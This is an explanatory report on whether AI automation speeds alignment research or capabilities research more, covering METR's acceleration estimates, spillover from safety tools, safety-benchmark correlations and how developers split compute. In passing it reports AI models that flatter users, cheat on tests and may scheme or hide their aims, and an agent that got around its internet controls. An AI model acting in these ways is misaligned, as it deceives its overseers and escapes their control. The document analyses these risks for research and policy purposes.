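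METR's estimate depends on models that the public can't use. Those models make it hard to maintain that there was one jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in pace, although the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that public models alone could support that account. He also reports that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks earlier. In September, before METR published its findings, the technology writer Ramez Naam had argued in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026) that OpenAI's results on real research tasks were flat. The two claims don't strictly conflict, because progress on such tasks could stall at one company while benchmark scores rise at another.

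Outsiders can't fully check METR's work, because Anthropic removed some of the evidence. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would help others go faster. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thinks they may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

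### Research without a score

Besides improving a known score, researchers in either field have to choose the question and recognise when an approach isn't working. Anthropic tested models on this judgement using 129 moments when a researcher there had taken a wrong turn. It gave each model the work up to that point and asked for a next step. A copy of Claude that was shown how the session ended then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The best model won 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

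These were moments when the human choice was known to be poor. At another 127 moments, the person had made a strong choice, and the models' suggestions beat it only about 20% of the time. The tests suggest that AI can already help researchers avoid some mistakes, but would often make things worse if it replaced their best decisions.

Whole projects also need someone to set the goal, and Anthropic reports that Claude's judgement about which goals to choose still has large gaps in both engineering and research. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the agents designed every trial, but people chose the problem and how to score it.

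Anthropic thinks AI can speed up capabilities research a great deal even if this weakness remains. It argues that ideas as big as the transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If alignment depends more on new concepts, as MIRI believes, the same weakness would slow alignment research more than capabilities research. Anthropic's tests of judgement don't measure that difference.

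### Comparing like with like

AI's research results in alignment and capabilities are most comparable on tasks with an automatic score. Evidence about real models is much harder to compare.

| Type of evidence | Alignment | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Improving a fixed score | Chen and colleagues' agents beat the best human ideas on seven faults; Wen and colleagues' agents scored 0.97, against 0.23 for two people | Claude made training code about 52 times as fast; a person reaches 4 times in four to eight hours |
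| Effect on production models | No clear gain on Sonnet 4; early Opus 4.8 reached 65%, against 72% after full training | Anthropic's models improved 1.9 times as fast, mostly because of AI |
| Source of the evidence | Anthropic and its research fellows | Anthropic for the code test; METR, using Anthropic's data, for the pace of improvement |

AI did very well on fixed scores in both fields. The scores can't be compared to see where it did better, because nobody can convert a share of a safety gap into a multiple of computing speed. The evidence on production models covers different things, since the alignment trials tested particular methods on particular models, while METR estimated how quickly a whole company was advancing.

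A matching figure for alignment would show how much faster models are becoming trustworthy and how much of the change is due to AI. The improvement in Claude's behaviour that Leike described in 2025 doesn't provide such a figure, because people and AI both contributed and the tests covered only some kinds of misbehaviour. Staff estimates don't provide one either, and the two polls asked different questions. The late 2025 poll asked alignment managers how many people they would give up to keep their AI tools, while the March 2026 poll asked research staff how much more they produced with a newer model.

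None of these studies uses the same method to measure both fields. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that existing data, which come mainly from capability benchmarks, may not show whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety. The metrics it proposes include how researchers spend their time. A more direct comparison would give the same agents alignment and capabilities problems that had taken people equally long to solve, with the same budget and expert judges for both.

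Until someone does this, METR's result at least shows how much AI would need to speed up alignment research. If AI has made capabilities research at Anthropic 1.45 times as fast, it must also have sped up alignment research there by at least 45% to have been neutral between them. In the invented race where alignment needs 30 years and dangerous AI is 10 years away, the same capabilities speedup would mean that alignment had to go more than 4.35 times as fast to finish first.

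Chen and colleagues think alignment could fall behind even after this early success, because repairs for more serious faults may take much longer to test. Their agents could try many methods because each took only half an hour to train, which allows at most 96 consecutive runs in 48 hours. More serious faults may appear only when an AI has worked on its own for days, and if each test lasts two days, an agent can run only one in the same 48 hours. They suggest training AI to predict which repairs will work, so that researchers can save the long experiments for the most promising ones.

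## Is building an AI research assistant itself a capabilities advance?

Chen and colleagues propose an AI that could predict which safety repairs will work. Such an AI would make alignment research much cheaper, but it might also learn to predict which training methods will produce a more powerful model, and frontier developers would pay a great deal for those predictions.

The size of the spillover depends on what the builders do. They may train a more capable model. They may write software around an existing model, for example to let it search papers, run experiments and keep track of a long project. Or they may produce material for safety work, such as training data, benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) and research plans.

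Training has the most direct effect on capabilities, because a skill a model learns for one purpose often helps with others. In a 2025 experiment called Logic-RL, a model with 7 billion parameters got better at competition mathematics after training on about 5,000 logic puzzles. A developer that trains a model to plan alignment experiments can give the same model to its capabilities teams. Even if it doesn't, other companies may copy the training method.

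Tools also spread easily, because most of them work for any subject. In 2022, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the questions they gave a version of GPT-3. The model's score on a test of school mathematics rose from about 10% to 41% without further training. Developers later trained models to reason at length before answering, which greatly improved their mathematics and programming. Someone trying to make a model better at philosophy could have found the same prompt.

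Material for safety tasks usually has fewer uses outside safety. A detailed plan for testing whether a model hides its aims would not help a capabilities team much. Tasks with automatic scores are riskier. With many tasks like the ones Chen and colleagues gave their agents, a developer could train an AI to do any kind of machine-learning research.

### Shared weaknesses

Some alignment researchers want to speed up progress on the AI abilities that alignment needs most, especially conceptual reasoning. Critics argue that largely the same weaknesses stop AI from doing alignment research and capabilities research. Today's systems often weigh evidence badly, lose track of their goal on long tasks and become unreliable when nobody can look up the right answer. Capabilities researchers also need good judgement when there is no answer to look up, such as when they have to choose one idea for an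 expensive training run.

Philosophy looks like the best exception, because alignment seems to need it more than capabilities research does. The critics accept this, but doubt that anyone can improve a model's philosophy without improving its reasoning about other messy questions. They say they would reconsider if shown a method that had improved a narrow skill in a language model and had no wider use. Their own evidence of transfer between logic puzzles and mathematics doesn't show how much training in philosophy would improve other reasoning, because both of those subjects have answers that a computer can check.

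The critics also think better reasoning wouldn't remove the main obstacle, which is that people can't yet trust an AI enough to leave alignment research to it. Current models still flatter users and cheat on tests. More capable models may acquire the missing research skills anyway, but they may not become more trustworthy. The critics would therefore work on trustworthiness directly, for example by making models less likely to recognise safety tests. They admit that this work can also speed up capabilities, since a model that cheats less is a better assistant for everyone, including capabilities researchers.

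Their last objection is that if dangerous AI comes sooner, people will have less time to negotiate a treaty, develop ways to verify how companies use computing power, or solve the long serial problems that worry Soares.

### The case for improving conceptual reasoning first

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to reduce the risk from misaligned AI, makes the opposing case in its essay *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* Its premise is that people will eventually be too slow to supervise AI research, and that a developer may have to hand the work of aligning the next models to AI in a hurry. The essay argues that the safest model to hand this work to is one only slightly above the minimum ability required, because more capable models are more likely to scheme and their work is harder for people to check.

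Carlsmith also warns that companies may not produce such a model by default, because they could keep improving the skills they can score until the model is already dangerous. If the missing skills came earlier, a weaker and safer model could do the work.

Redwood Research suggests training models on tasks that need judgement but can eventually be scored, such as forecasting or making decisions in games with high uncertainty. Developers could also pay experts for feedback on conceptual work, test which kinds of training improve models' conceptual work, and do more of those. This plan relies on skills transferring from tasks that people can score to tasks they can't. The skills would transfer to capabilities research in the same way.

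Redwood Research concedes that "some general acceleration might be unavoidable", but it thinks that making AI generally more useful would clearly speed up AI progress and would rarely be worthwhile.

A small calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose a model good enough for conceptual alignment research is H years away and dangerous AI is C years away, so that researchers have C − H years to use the model. Targeted work brings the model forward by h years. It also brings dangerous AI forward by t·h years, where t measures how much of the gain spills over. The time for using the model then grows by

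h(1 − t)

while all other safety work loses t·h years. If H is 4, C is 5, h is 1 and t is 0.25, researchers get 21 months with the model instead of 12, and everyone else loses three months. If t is 1, researchers gain nothing and everyone else loses a year. Nobody has measured t, and the critics' argument amounts to a claim that it is high.

Even a low t helps only if the developer uses the extra time well. A company that keeps training until a fixed date will end up with an equally powerful model that also reasons better about strategy, which could make it a better schemer. If a company still has people check every result, the checking will hold it back. The plan therefore suits a cautious company with a lead over its rivals. Redwood Research itself worries that companies will be biased toward building ever more capable models and may use safety as an excuse.

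### What happened with human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best-known case of alignment research that also advanced capabilities. In one experiment in the original 2017 paper, researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip using about 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

The commercial value became clear in 2022, when OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3. People preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. The training mostly made the models' existing abilities easier to use, and at first it lowered their scores on several standard language tests. But a company that can satisfy its customers with a model less than a hundredth of the size has made AI much cheaper, which counts as a capabilities advance.

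*Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, an essay aimed partly at capabilities researchers, treats the overlap between alignment and capabilities work as an attraction. It calls human feedback the most prominent case of alignment work improving capabilities and lists other areas that could advance both, including factual accuracy, scalable oversight and training models to correct their own mistakes.

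People who worry about the speed of AI progress see the same history as a warning. *Alignment Research Accelerates AI Progress* describes human feedback as crucial to making language models useful. It predicts that alignment research will contribute even more to building automated researchers, because developers will have to stop these systems from gaming the tests of their work.

Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper, defended the work in 2023. He argued that researchers needed to train AI on human judgements before they could study harder problems, such as how to supervise AI on tasks that people can't judge unaided. He also thought that companies would soon have adopted this method or a similar one anyway. OpenAI's results give him some support, because training GPT-3 to imitate answers written by people improved it considerably before OpenAI used any human comparisons of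 its answers.

The dispute is hard to settle because it depends on how long companies would have taken to find a substitute for the method. If finding one would have taken only a few months, the method did little to hasten dangerous AI, however much it helped ChatGPT. If it would have taken years, alignment researchers sped up the industry considerably, but they also gained years of experience with a method that much later alignment work builds on.

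*Alignment Research Accelerates AI Progress* recommends building general alignment benchmarks instead, which automated researchers could later try to improve on. One type of test would plant a flaw in a programming task and check whether the model exploits it to cheat. But according to the essay, people would struggle to invent flaws subtle enough for a superhuman model and would probably need help from AI they already trust. A benchmark also has to measure something other than general ability, or the easiest way to raise the score will be to build a more capable model.

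### Which safety benchmarks measure capabilities?

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how often that happens. The title means presenting capability gains as progress on safety.

They took the results of 26 chat models on 12 capabilities benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then used a statistical method called principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of results on which the models differed most. They called this combination the capabilities score, and it captured about 71% of the variation.

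They next ranked the models by capabilities score and by score on each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means one reverses the other. A higher safety score always meant a safer model, so a negative correlation means more capable models tended to do worse on safety.

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capabilities |
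|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Graduate-level science, used to study scalable oversight | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Treating groups of people equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resisting human-written attempts to get around safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
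| Not seeking power in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −46.1% |
| Not repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

For comparison, the average correlation between two capabilities benchmarks was 67.5%. Ren and colleagues concluded that, by this standard, around half of the safety benchmarks largely measured general ability. A company could raise its scores on them just by training a bigger model.

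The way a benchmark calculates its score can matter as much as its subject. A well-calibrated model is right 90% of the time when it says it is 90% sure. One common measure of this, the Brier score, is the sum of two parts:

Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p)

Here c is the model's stated confidence and p is the fraction of answers at that confidence that are right. A lower score is better. A model that is always 90% sure and right 90% of the time scores 0.09, while one that is always 60% sure and right 60% of the time scores 0.24, although the two are equally well calibrated. The second part of the formula rewards accuracy. Among the chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure based only on the first part had a correlation of 20.1%.

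These correlations describe differences between models, not the effect of a safety method on one model. Chen and colleagues' agents, for example, had to repair the model they were given. Its ability to follow instructions seems to have fallen, so greater general ability is unlikely to explain their results. Ren and colleagues agree that holding the model constant can help, but think people stop doing so once a benchmark becomes popular. They also warn that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good.

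Their models are now old, but later studies also found that safety benchmarks behave differently from capabilities benchmarks. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examines 56 benchmarks. Those meant to test the same capability tend to rank models in a similar order, while those meant to test the same safety property don't. The study doesn't attribute this disagreement to poor design, since a property such as honesty may have several separate parts.

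*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reports a similar pattern for 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. One underlying trait explained only 47% of the variation between models, while three explained 77%. Models that were stricter about harmful requests also tended to refuse harmless ones more often. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for AI agents, the median correlation between benchmarks was only 0.22. If two benchmarks each had a correlation of 0.8 with general ability and nothing else in common, their correlation with each other would be about 0.64. General ability therefore probably doesn't dominate most of the audited benchmarks.

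This reduces the concern about spillover into capabilities, but it also makes safety benchmarks less useful as targets. An assistant that learns to raise one safety score may do little for capabilities or for other kinds of safety.

### Would developers build these tools anyway?

Builders often answer worries about spillover by pointing out that frontier developers already spend billions of dollars on better models and agents. They argue that a small alignment group can add little to that effort, so it may as well use its skills to help safety.

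The reply that companies would soon build such a tool anyway reduces the benefit of building it as well as the harm. Suppose a tool makes alignment research 10% faster and capabilities research 2% faster, and companies would have released an equivalent six months later. Building it early gives alignment about 18 extra days of progress and capabilities about four. If companies would have taken five years, both gains would be ten times as large. The ratio is the same either way, so if the harm outweighs the benefit over five years, it also does over six months. The reply is stronger when the general part of a tool would have appeared anyway but the part that serves alignment wouldn't.

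If an alignment group doesn't build a tool around existing models, someone else often will. Companies have a strong incentive to automate work on agent software, as Wehner's ratings reflect, and several frontier developers already sell coding agents. An alignment group that adapts one to run interpretability experiments adds little to capabilities. This argument is weaker for a new technique that works on any subject, but even then someone else may be close to finding it. For example, a team at Google published a way of prompting models to reason in steps a few months before Kojima and colleagues published a similar one.

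For training, the reply works only when builders improve abilities that companies are already pursuing. It fails for conceptual reasoning, where the main reason to do the work is that companies neglect it. If they do neglect it, safety-minded builders can make a large difference to alignment, but they are also responsible for any resulting capabilities gains. Redwood Research and Carlsmith both expect commercial demand to solve part of the problem, and to that extent builders would add less to both alignment and capabilities. A safety team inside a frontier developer also can't easily use the reply, because the team trains the models that the company sells.

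Keeping a training method secret may not prevent other companies from matching its results for long. OpenAI hid the full reasoning of its first reasoning model, released in September 2024, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published a model with comparable results about four months later.

Companies are least likely to produce safety data, benchmarks and research plans without outside help. The argument that companies would do the work anyway therefore mostly fails here, but builders also have less need of it, because little of this work helps capabilities. Builders should be more careful with benchmarks that any stronger model would score well on, and with large collections of automatically scored research tasks.

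### Enhancement has little direct spillover

The biotechnology of enhancement raises almost none of these problems. More accurate polygenic scores and ways to give a stem cell the right epigenomic state don't help anyone train a language model. Laboratories may use AI to analyse genomes, but they mostly borrow methods from AI researchers rather than contribute new ones. S in the earlier spillover formula is therefore close to zero while people develop the technology, whereas with an AI research assistant it can become large as soon as the assistant works.

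Enhancing adults with methods that record the brain could be an exception. Redwood Research's list of speculative ways to align AI includes copying aspects of the brain's structure and training models to predict brain scans. If either worked, detailed recordings from implants might help people build more capable AI too. Embryo selection and germline editing don't require such recordings.

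## How is computing power divided between alignment and capabilities?

AI research labour requires computing power, or "compute". Each agent needs compute for inference, which means running a trained model to produce answers, and most of its experiments need more to train or test other models. A company can buy compute in bulk and move it between projects within days, whereas people take years to train and may refuse to change fields. The share of AI labour that goes to alignment therefore depends largely on alignment's share of the compute budget.

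The supply of computing power is still limited. Demand for tokens, the units of text that models process, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them, according to a May 2026 estimate by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. When chips are short, an agent working on alignment uses chips that a customer or another research team could have used.

### When labour is scarce and when compute is scarce

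Extra researchers speed up some work much more than extra chips do. A theorist looking for a flaw in an argument needs hardly any compute, so labour is the limit. A team comparing ten designs at the scale of a frontier model is limited by compute, because hiring more people won't make the training runs finish sooner.

A common simplified model combines the two:

pace of research = labour^α × compute^(1−α)

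The closer α is to 1, the more a field gains from labour alone. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that AI progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast, which makes α about 0.43 for capabilities. Anthropic had estimated that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it was seeing. If that means researchers working 40 times as fast, α is about 0.19.

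Suppose α is 0.43 for capabilities and 0.7 for alignment (the second value is invented). Five times as much labour, with no extra compute, would make capabilities research twice as fast and alignment research 3.1 times as fast. But if the company also doubled the compute for capabilities experiments, capabilities research would be 3 times as fast, and alignment's advantage would almost disappear.

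Some evidence suggests that α is higher for alignment. Chen and colleagues' agents trained each model for half an hour on one chip, and Wehner rated safety research as much less dependent on compute than capabilities research. But some alignment research needs a lot of compute. Anthropic researchers who identified millions of concepts inside Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 thought that finding all of the model's concepts by the same method would take much more compute than training the model had. An enhanced researcher who wanted to run that experiment would still have to ask a developer for chips, while one working on conceptual questions would need very few.

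### OpenAI's 20% pledge

The best-known promise of compute for alignment came in July 2023, when OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI far more intelligent than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the compute the company had secured by that month, spread over four years.

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that OpenAI's alignment team never received anything close to the promised 20%, according to about six people familiar with the team. OpenAI reviewed compute budgets every quarter, and its leaders routinely rejected the team's requests for extra chips between reviews. The company didn't respond to Kahn's questions. It disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024, after both its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned.

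Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. Most of Kahn's sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, then a board member, voted to fire chief executive Sam Altman, who then returned. They thought the team had lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments over compute, but one source said the shortage had existed from the start. Tech Brew cites a later New Yorker report that the team got only about 1 to 2% of the compute, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

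The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it referred to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Suppose this was enough for 100 units of computing a year, and that OpenAI used 100 units in the first year and doubled its use each year after that. It would use 1,500 units over the four years. The team would get about 5% of that if the pledge meant 20 units every year, or 1.3% if it meant 20 units spread over four years. One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team which reading was right.

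OpenAI's researchers still had to apply to top executives for computing credits in early 2026, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). People close to the company said that researchers who didn't work on language models often got no credits, or too few to test their ideas. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, denied that the company was neglecting long-term research and said such research received most of the company's compute. But he was counting work towards an automated researcher as long-term research, so we can't tell from his answer how much compute went to alignment.

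### What developers disclosed in 2026

Anthropic has published the most specific figures. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, safety work received about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development. Safety work received about 12% of the part used for AI-driven research and development, so it must have received less than 6% of the rest.

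Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) lists alignment, interpretability and evaluations as examples of what Anthropic counted as safety. Alignment research alone may therefore have received less compute than safety as a whole. However, Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic calls the estimates conservative and considers compute an imperfect measure because some safety research relies more on human expertise.

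By the break-even test described earlier, new labour favours alignment if alignment gets a larger share of it than of existing labour. The rise from 6% to 12% doesn't show this, because the 6% is a share of chips rather than researchers. Safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so safety teams may already make up more than 12% of Anthropic's research staff. If so, the AI labour would favour capabilities.

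No other frontier developer appears to have published a comparable split. OpenAI has disclosed how much AI labour it uses, but not how much of it goes to alignment. *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company counted 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The 20% figure in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) is easy to confuse with the 2023 pledge, but it refers to the extra compute used for new safety monitoring. Monitoring AI systems may prevent accidents, but it isn't alignment research.

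Reviewers with inside access can't always fill these gaps. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers say that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests tracking the capital share of research spending, which would show how quickly developers are shifting spending from people to chips. Outsiders would need separate figures for safety and capabilities to see how this shift affects alignment.

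### What the pauses changed

Anthropic's sample week came before the pauses of August and September 2026. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* says that OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to release and kept its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI used the time to secure its research environments and expand monitoring.

The Press Trust of India reported that in September, after an agent got around its internet controls, OpenAI announced a pause covering training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Such a pause could also stop alignment experiments that need those models. Pausing capabilities work frees chips and staff, but someone still has to assign them to alignment and let alignment work continue.

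Some of that reassignment did happen. Chen said in September that OpenAI had moved 5 to 10% of its compute from training new models to safety work, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic and OpenAI Redirect Resources to AI Safety Amid Revenue Losses*. If safety had previously received 5% of all compute and training new models 60%, the move would have doubled or tripled safety's compute while cutting training compute by only 8 to 17%.

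The actual shares are unknown. OpenAI's response to the summer's incidents included security work as well as alignment. According to the same report, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since announced a six-week delay in training its next model. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety projects and was reassigning 100 more. Neither company appears to have published a before-and-after comparison of its compute.

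### Outside money

Governments and charities could fund some of the alignment work that developers don't, but their budgets are tiny compared with developers'. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which funds outside researchers, launched in July 2025 with £15 million and had grown to about £27 million (roughly $36 million) by February 2026, partly with money from OpenAI. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for about $40 million of technical safety research in early 2025. There is no complete public total for safety funding.

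Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. That is about $83 million an hour, which is more than both safety programmes cost together. Much of the $725 billion pays for data centres that serve customers, so it greatly overstates spending on capabilities research. But a company that owns the chips can later use them for research, an option a charity doesn't have. Anthropic alone has deals for $500 billion of compute, according to a list by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

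Outside funding could soon grow much larger. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* reports that the company will put 5% of its shares into the fund. For every $100 billion that Anthropic is worth, the stake would be worth $5 billion, more than 60 times the two safety programmes combined. However, Anthropic hasn't reserved the money for safety. It mentions donations to nonprofits, direct payments to particular groups and help with AI's effects on jobs. The fund would also receive more shares as the company's value rises, so its resources would depend on the commercial success of the systems that alignment researchers are trying to make safe.

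### What $10 million buys

AI could let small budgets buy much more labour. Chen and colleagues spent $4 an hour in model fees on each agent and paid human researchers $150 an hour. At those rates, $10 million buys 2.5 million agent-hours, or 1,250 work-years of 2,000 hours each, compared with about 33 work-years from human researchers.

Those prices leave out the compute for experiments, which can matter more than the wages. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* also reports that the agents in Wen and colleagues' earlier trial used about $18,000 of computing and model fees in 800 hours. That is $22.50 an hour, so if model fees were again $4 an hour, experiments cost about $18.50 an hour. The table applies that rate, and an invented rate of $1,000 an hour, to both agents and people.

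| Experiment compute per hour of work | Work-years of AI labour for $10 million | Work-years of human labour for $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,250 | 33 |
| $18.50 | 222 | 30 |
| $1,000 | 5.0 | 4.3 |

Agents provide almost 38 times as much labour as people when experiments are free, but only about 15% more when experiments cost $1,000 an hour. Cheap AI labour therefore helps most with research that needs few chips. This should favour alignment as long as researchers can learn what they need from small models. If they have to test their methods on frontier models, most of the advantage disappears.

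Checking the agents' work also costs money. If a person had to spend one hour reviewing every 20 agent-hours, the review would add $7.50 to the cost of each agent-hour, nearly twice the cost of the agent itself. An hour of an agent's work also isn't always worth an hour of a person's, especially on conceptual questions.

A developer's own AI workforce is still far larger than $10 million could sustain for long. Mint reports that in August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. At $4 an hour each, they would cost $120,000 an hour, and $10 million would pay for them for about three and a half days. If 12% of them worked on safety, which is only a guess based on safety's share of AI-driven compute, $10 million would pay for those 3,600 agents for about 29 days. A modest change in how one developer assigns its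 agents could therefore matter more than a large grant.

### Would developers put human-level AI to work on alignment?

Many plans for aligning superintelligence assume that developers will assign a large part of their AI labour to alignment once it can do the work of good human researchers. Sceptics answer that developers already employ human researchers and have most of them work on capabilities. A company that believes alignment should come first once AI reaches that level could start by moving its human staff to alignment. Companies usually hold back because of competition, and a rival will probably still be only a few months behind when human-level AI arrives.

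The more hopeful view is that companies will act differently once the danger is obvious. Today's models are less dangerous than human-level AI would be, so a company can favour capabilities now and still plan to change later. This view gets some support from 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic accepted delays and lost revenue, and moved staff to safety, after AI agents broke into outside systems. But OpenAI moved only 5 to 10% of its compute, and it was responding to incidents that everyone could see. A model that hid its aims might not cause a visible incident until it was too late to respond.

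Optimists also point out that alignment's share may not need to rise. If a developer always gives alignment 5% of its labour, alignment labour will grow tenfold whenever the total does. If chips limit capabilities research more than they limit alignment, alignment will catch up somewhat. The sceptics' best reply is that this may still be too little, because equal growth, as in the race model, leaves alignment proportionally as far behind as before.

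Companies will fund some alignment work anyway because it helps them sell products. Customers want agents that ignore malicious instructions hidden in a web page, for example, and a company that can't provide them will lose business. But a company that funds alignment only where misalignment hurts its products will focus on faults that customers notice. It has much less reason to study how a future superintelligence might behave, particularly if the research takes years and produces nothing to sell.

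A company with a lead over its rivals could do much more alignment research by pausing capabilities research. If Anthropic assigned all 30,000 agents to alignment for a month, they would do about 11,000 work-years of research. At a 12% share, the same amount would take more than eight months. The company could also run alignment experiments on the chips it had set aside for capabilities. But if its lead were less than a month, a rival would overtake it during the pause. A month also wouldn't be enough to finish long projects whose steps must be done in order, however many agents worked on them.

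### Fixed shares and caps on capabilities research

A binding rule would reduce the need to trust a company's future intentions. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers. A regulator tries to minimise the risk of catastrophe while limiting how much service customers lose and how long the company can delay any new capability.

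Extra compute for safety can come from capabilities research or from customers. Taking it from capabilities research gives safety researchers more time before each advance, but it also delays the end of the dangerous period and the better services that customers would get afterwards. Taking it from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive. Gan finds that if those later services would be enough of an improvement, the company loses less by taking compute only from customers. Otherwise, it should take some from capabilities research as well.

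In the main version of the model, moving compute from serving customers to safety research early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the risk starts lower. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research does at most one percentage point better, which is surprising if the main worry is the speed of capabilities research. But the result depends on how much a given amount of compute improves safety, which nobody has measured. If the bottleneck is people who can judge conceptual work, extra compute will help less and extra time may help more. Gan also finds that committing to a constant share before anyone knows how productive safety research will be makes the outcome only slightly worse, unless the safety work itself advances capabilities.

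In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose limiting capabilities research directly. In their example, capabilities research falls from 66% to 20% of a company's compute, and 51% goes to serving customers. In the simplified model with α at 0.43, this cut would roughly halve the pace of capabilities research if labour stayed the same. If AI labour fell in the same proportion as compute, the pace would drop to about 30% of its earlier level. The slowdown would help serial alignment work even if alignment received no extra compute.

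To verify the limit, each company would record all its computing jobs in a database, including who ran each one, on which chips and for how long. Auditors would need to sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else. Dean and Larsen warn that companies under pressure could find ways around the basic version of this system, but argue that further measures could keep the error to about 6%.

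The LessWrong user ptd makes a more modest proposal in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (2026). ptd wants developers to give safety a quarter of their compute by the time a model scores 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and more after that. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, scores 169. ptd bases the 25% on nuclear power, where safety often accounts for 20 to 30% of a plant's capital costs. The comparison is loose, because engineers know far more about how reactors fail than anyone knows about superintelligence. ptd considers 25% too low, but hopes that companies would accept it and set a precedent for stricter rules.

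Requiring a minimum share of compute for safety doesn't necessarily stop capabilities compute from growing. If a company triples its total compute while raising safety's share from 6% to 25%, it could still more than double the compute it uses for capabilities. A cap on capabilities compute prevents this only if it limits the absolute amount, since 20% of a much larger total may exceed 66% of today's. The effect of either rule also depends on how auditors classify work that serves both safety and capabilities. If auditors had counted all training with human feedback as safety research, OpenAI could have met part of a safety quota by building ChatGPT.

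## Who gets to use the strongest research models?

Compute is more useful to a team that has a better model to run on it. Frontier developers decide who gets each new model and when. Their own researchers use it first, then selected partners, then paying customers. Some months later, another company usually releases an open-weight model of similar ability, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own chips.

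### How a new model spreads

Anthropic's staff were already using Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026. The Decoder reported that the company asked 130 of them that month how much it helped. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April and gave it to selected organisations, mainly so they could fix weaknesses in important software before attackers found them. It didn't plan a general release, so most customers had to wait for later models.

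GPT-6 Astra reached customers sooner. Reuters reported in August that OpenAI had paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls, so staff were using the model by 7 August at the latest. According to AFP, OpenAI began giving it to selected customers on 3 September. The company said that paying ChatGPT users and outside developers would get it over the following days. OpenAI's staff therefore had Astra at least 27 days before its first customers did.

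Developers also keep some models to themselves for longer. The Indian Express reports that METR found Anthropic had finished training three models between July and October 2026 and still hadn't released them in early November. The newest, codenamed Model 4, scored 178.6 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5, which the public can use, scored 174.5. At the index's recent pace of roughly 29 points a year, the difference is about seven weeks of progress.

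Getting a model even a few months earlier can matter to researchers. Anthropic staff told METR that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, they had reported only half that gain with Claude Mythos 5. They probably overestimated both times, but if the ratio between the two estimates is roughly right, an outside researcher using a model a few months old gets much less help than an Anthropic employee.

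### Restrictions aimed at attackers

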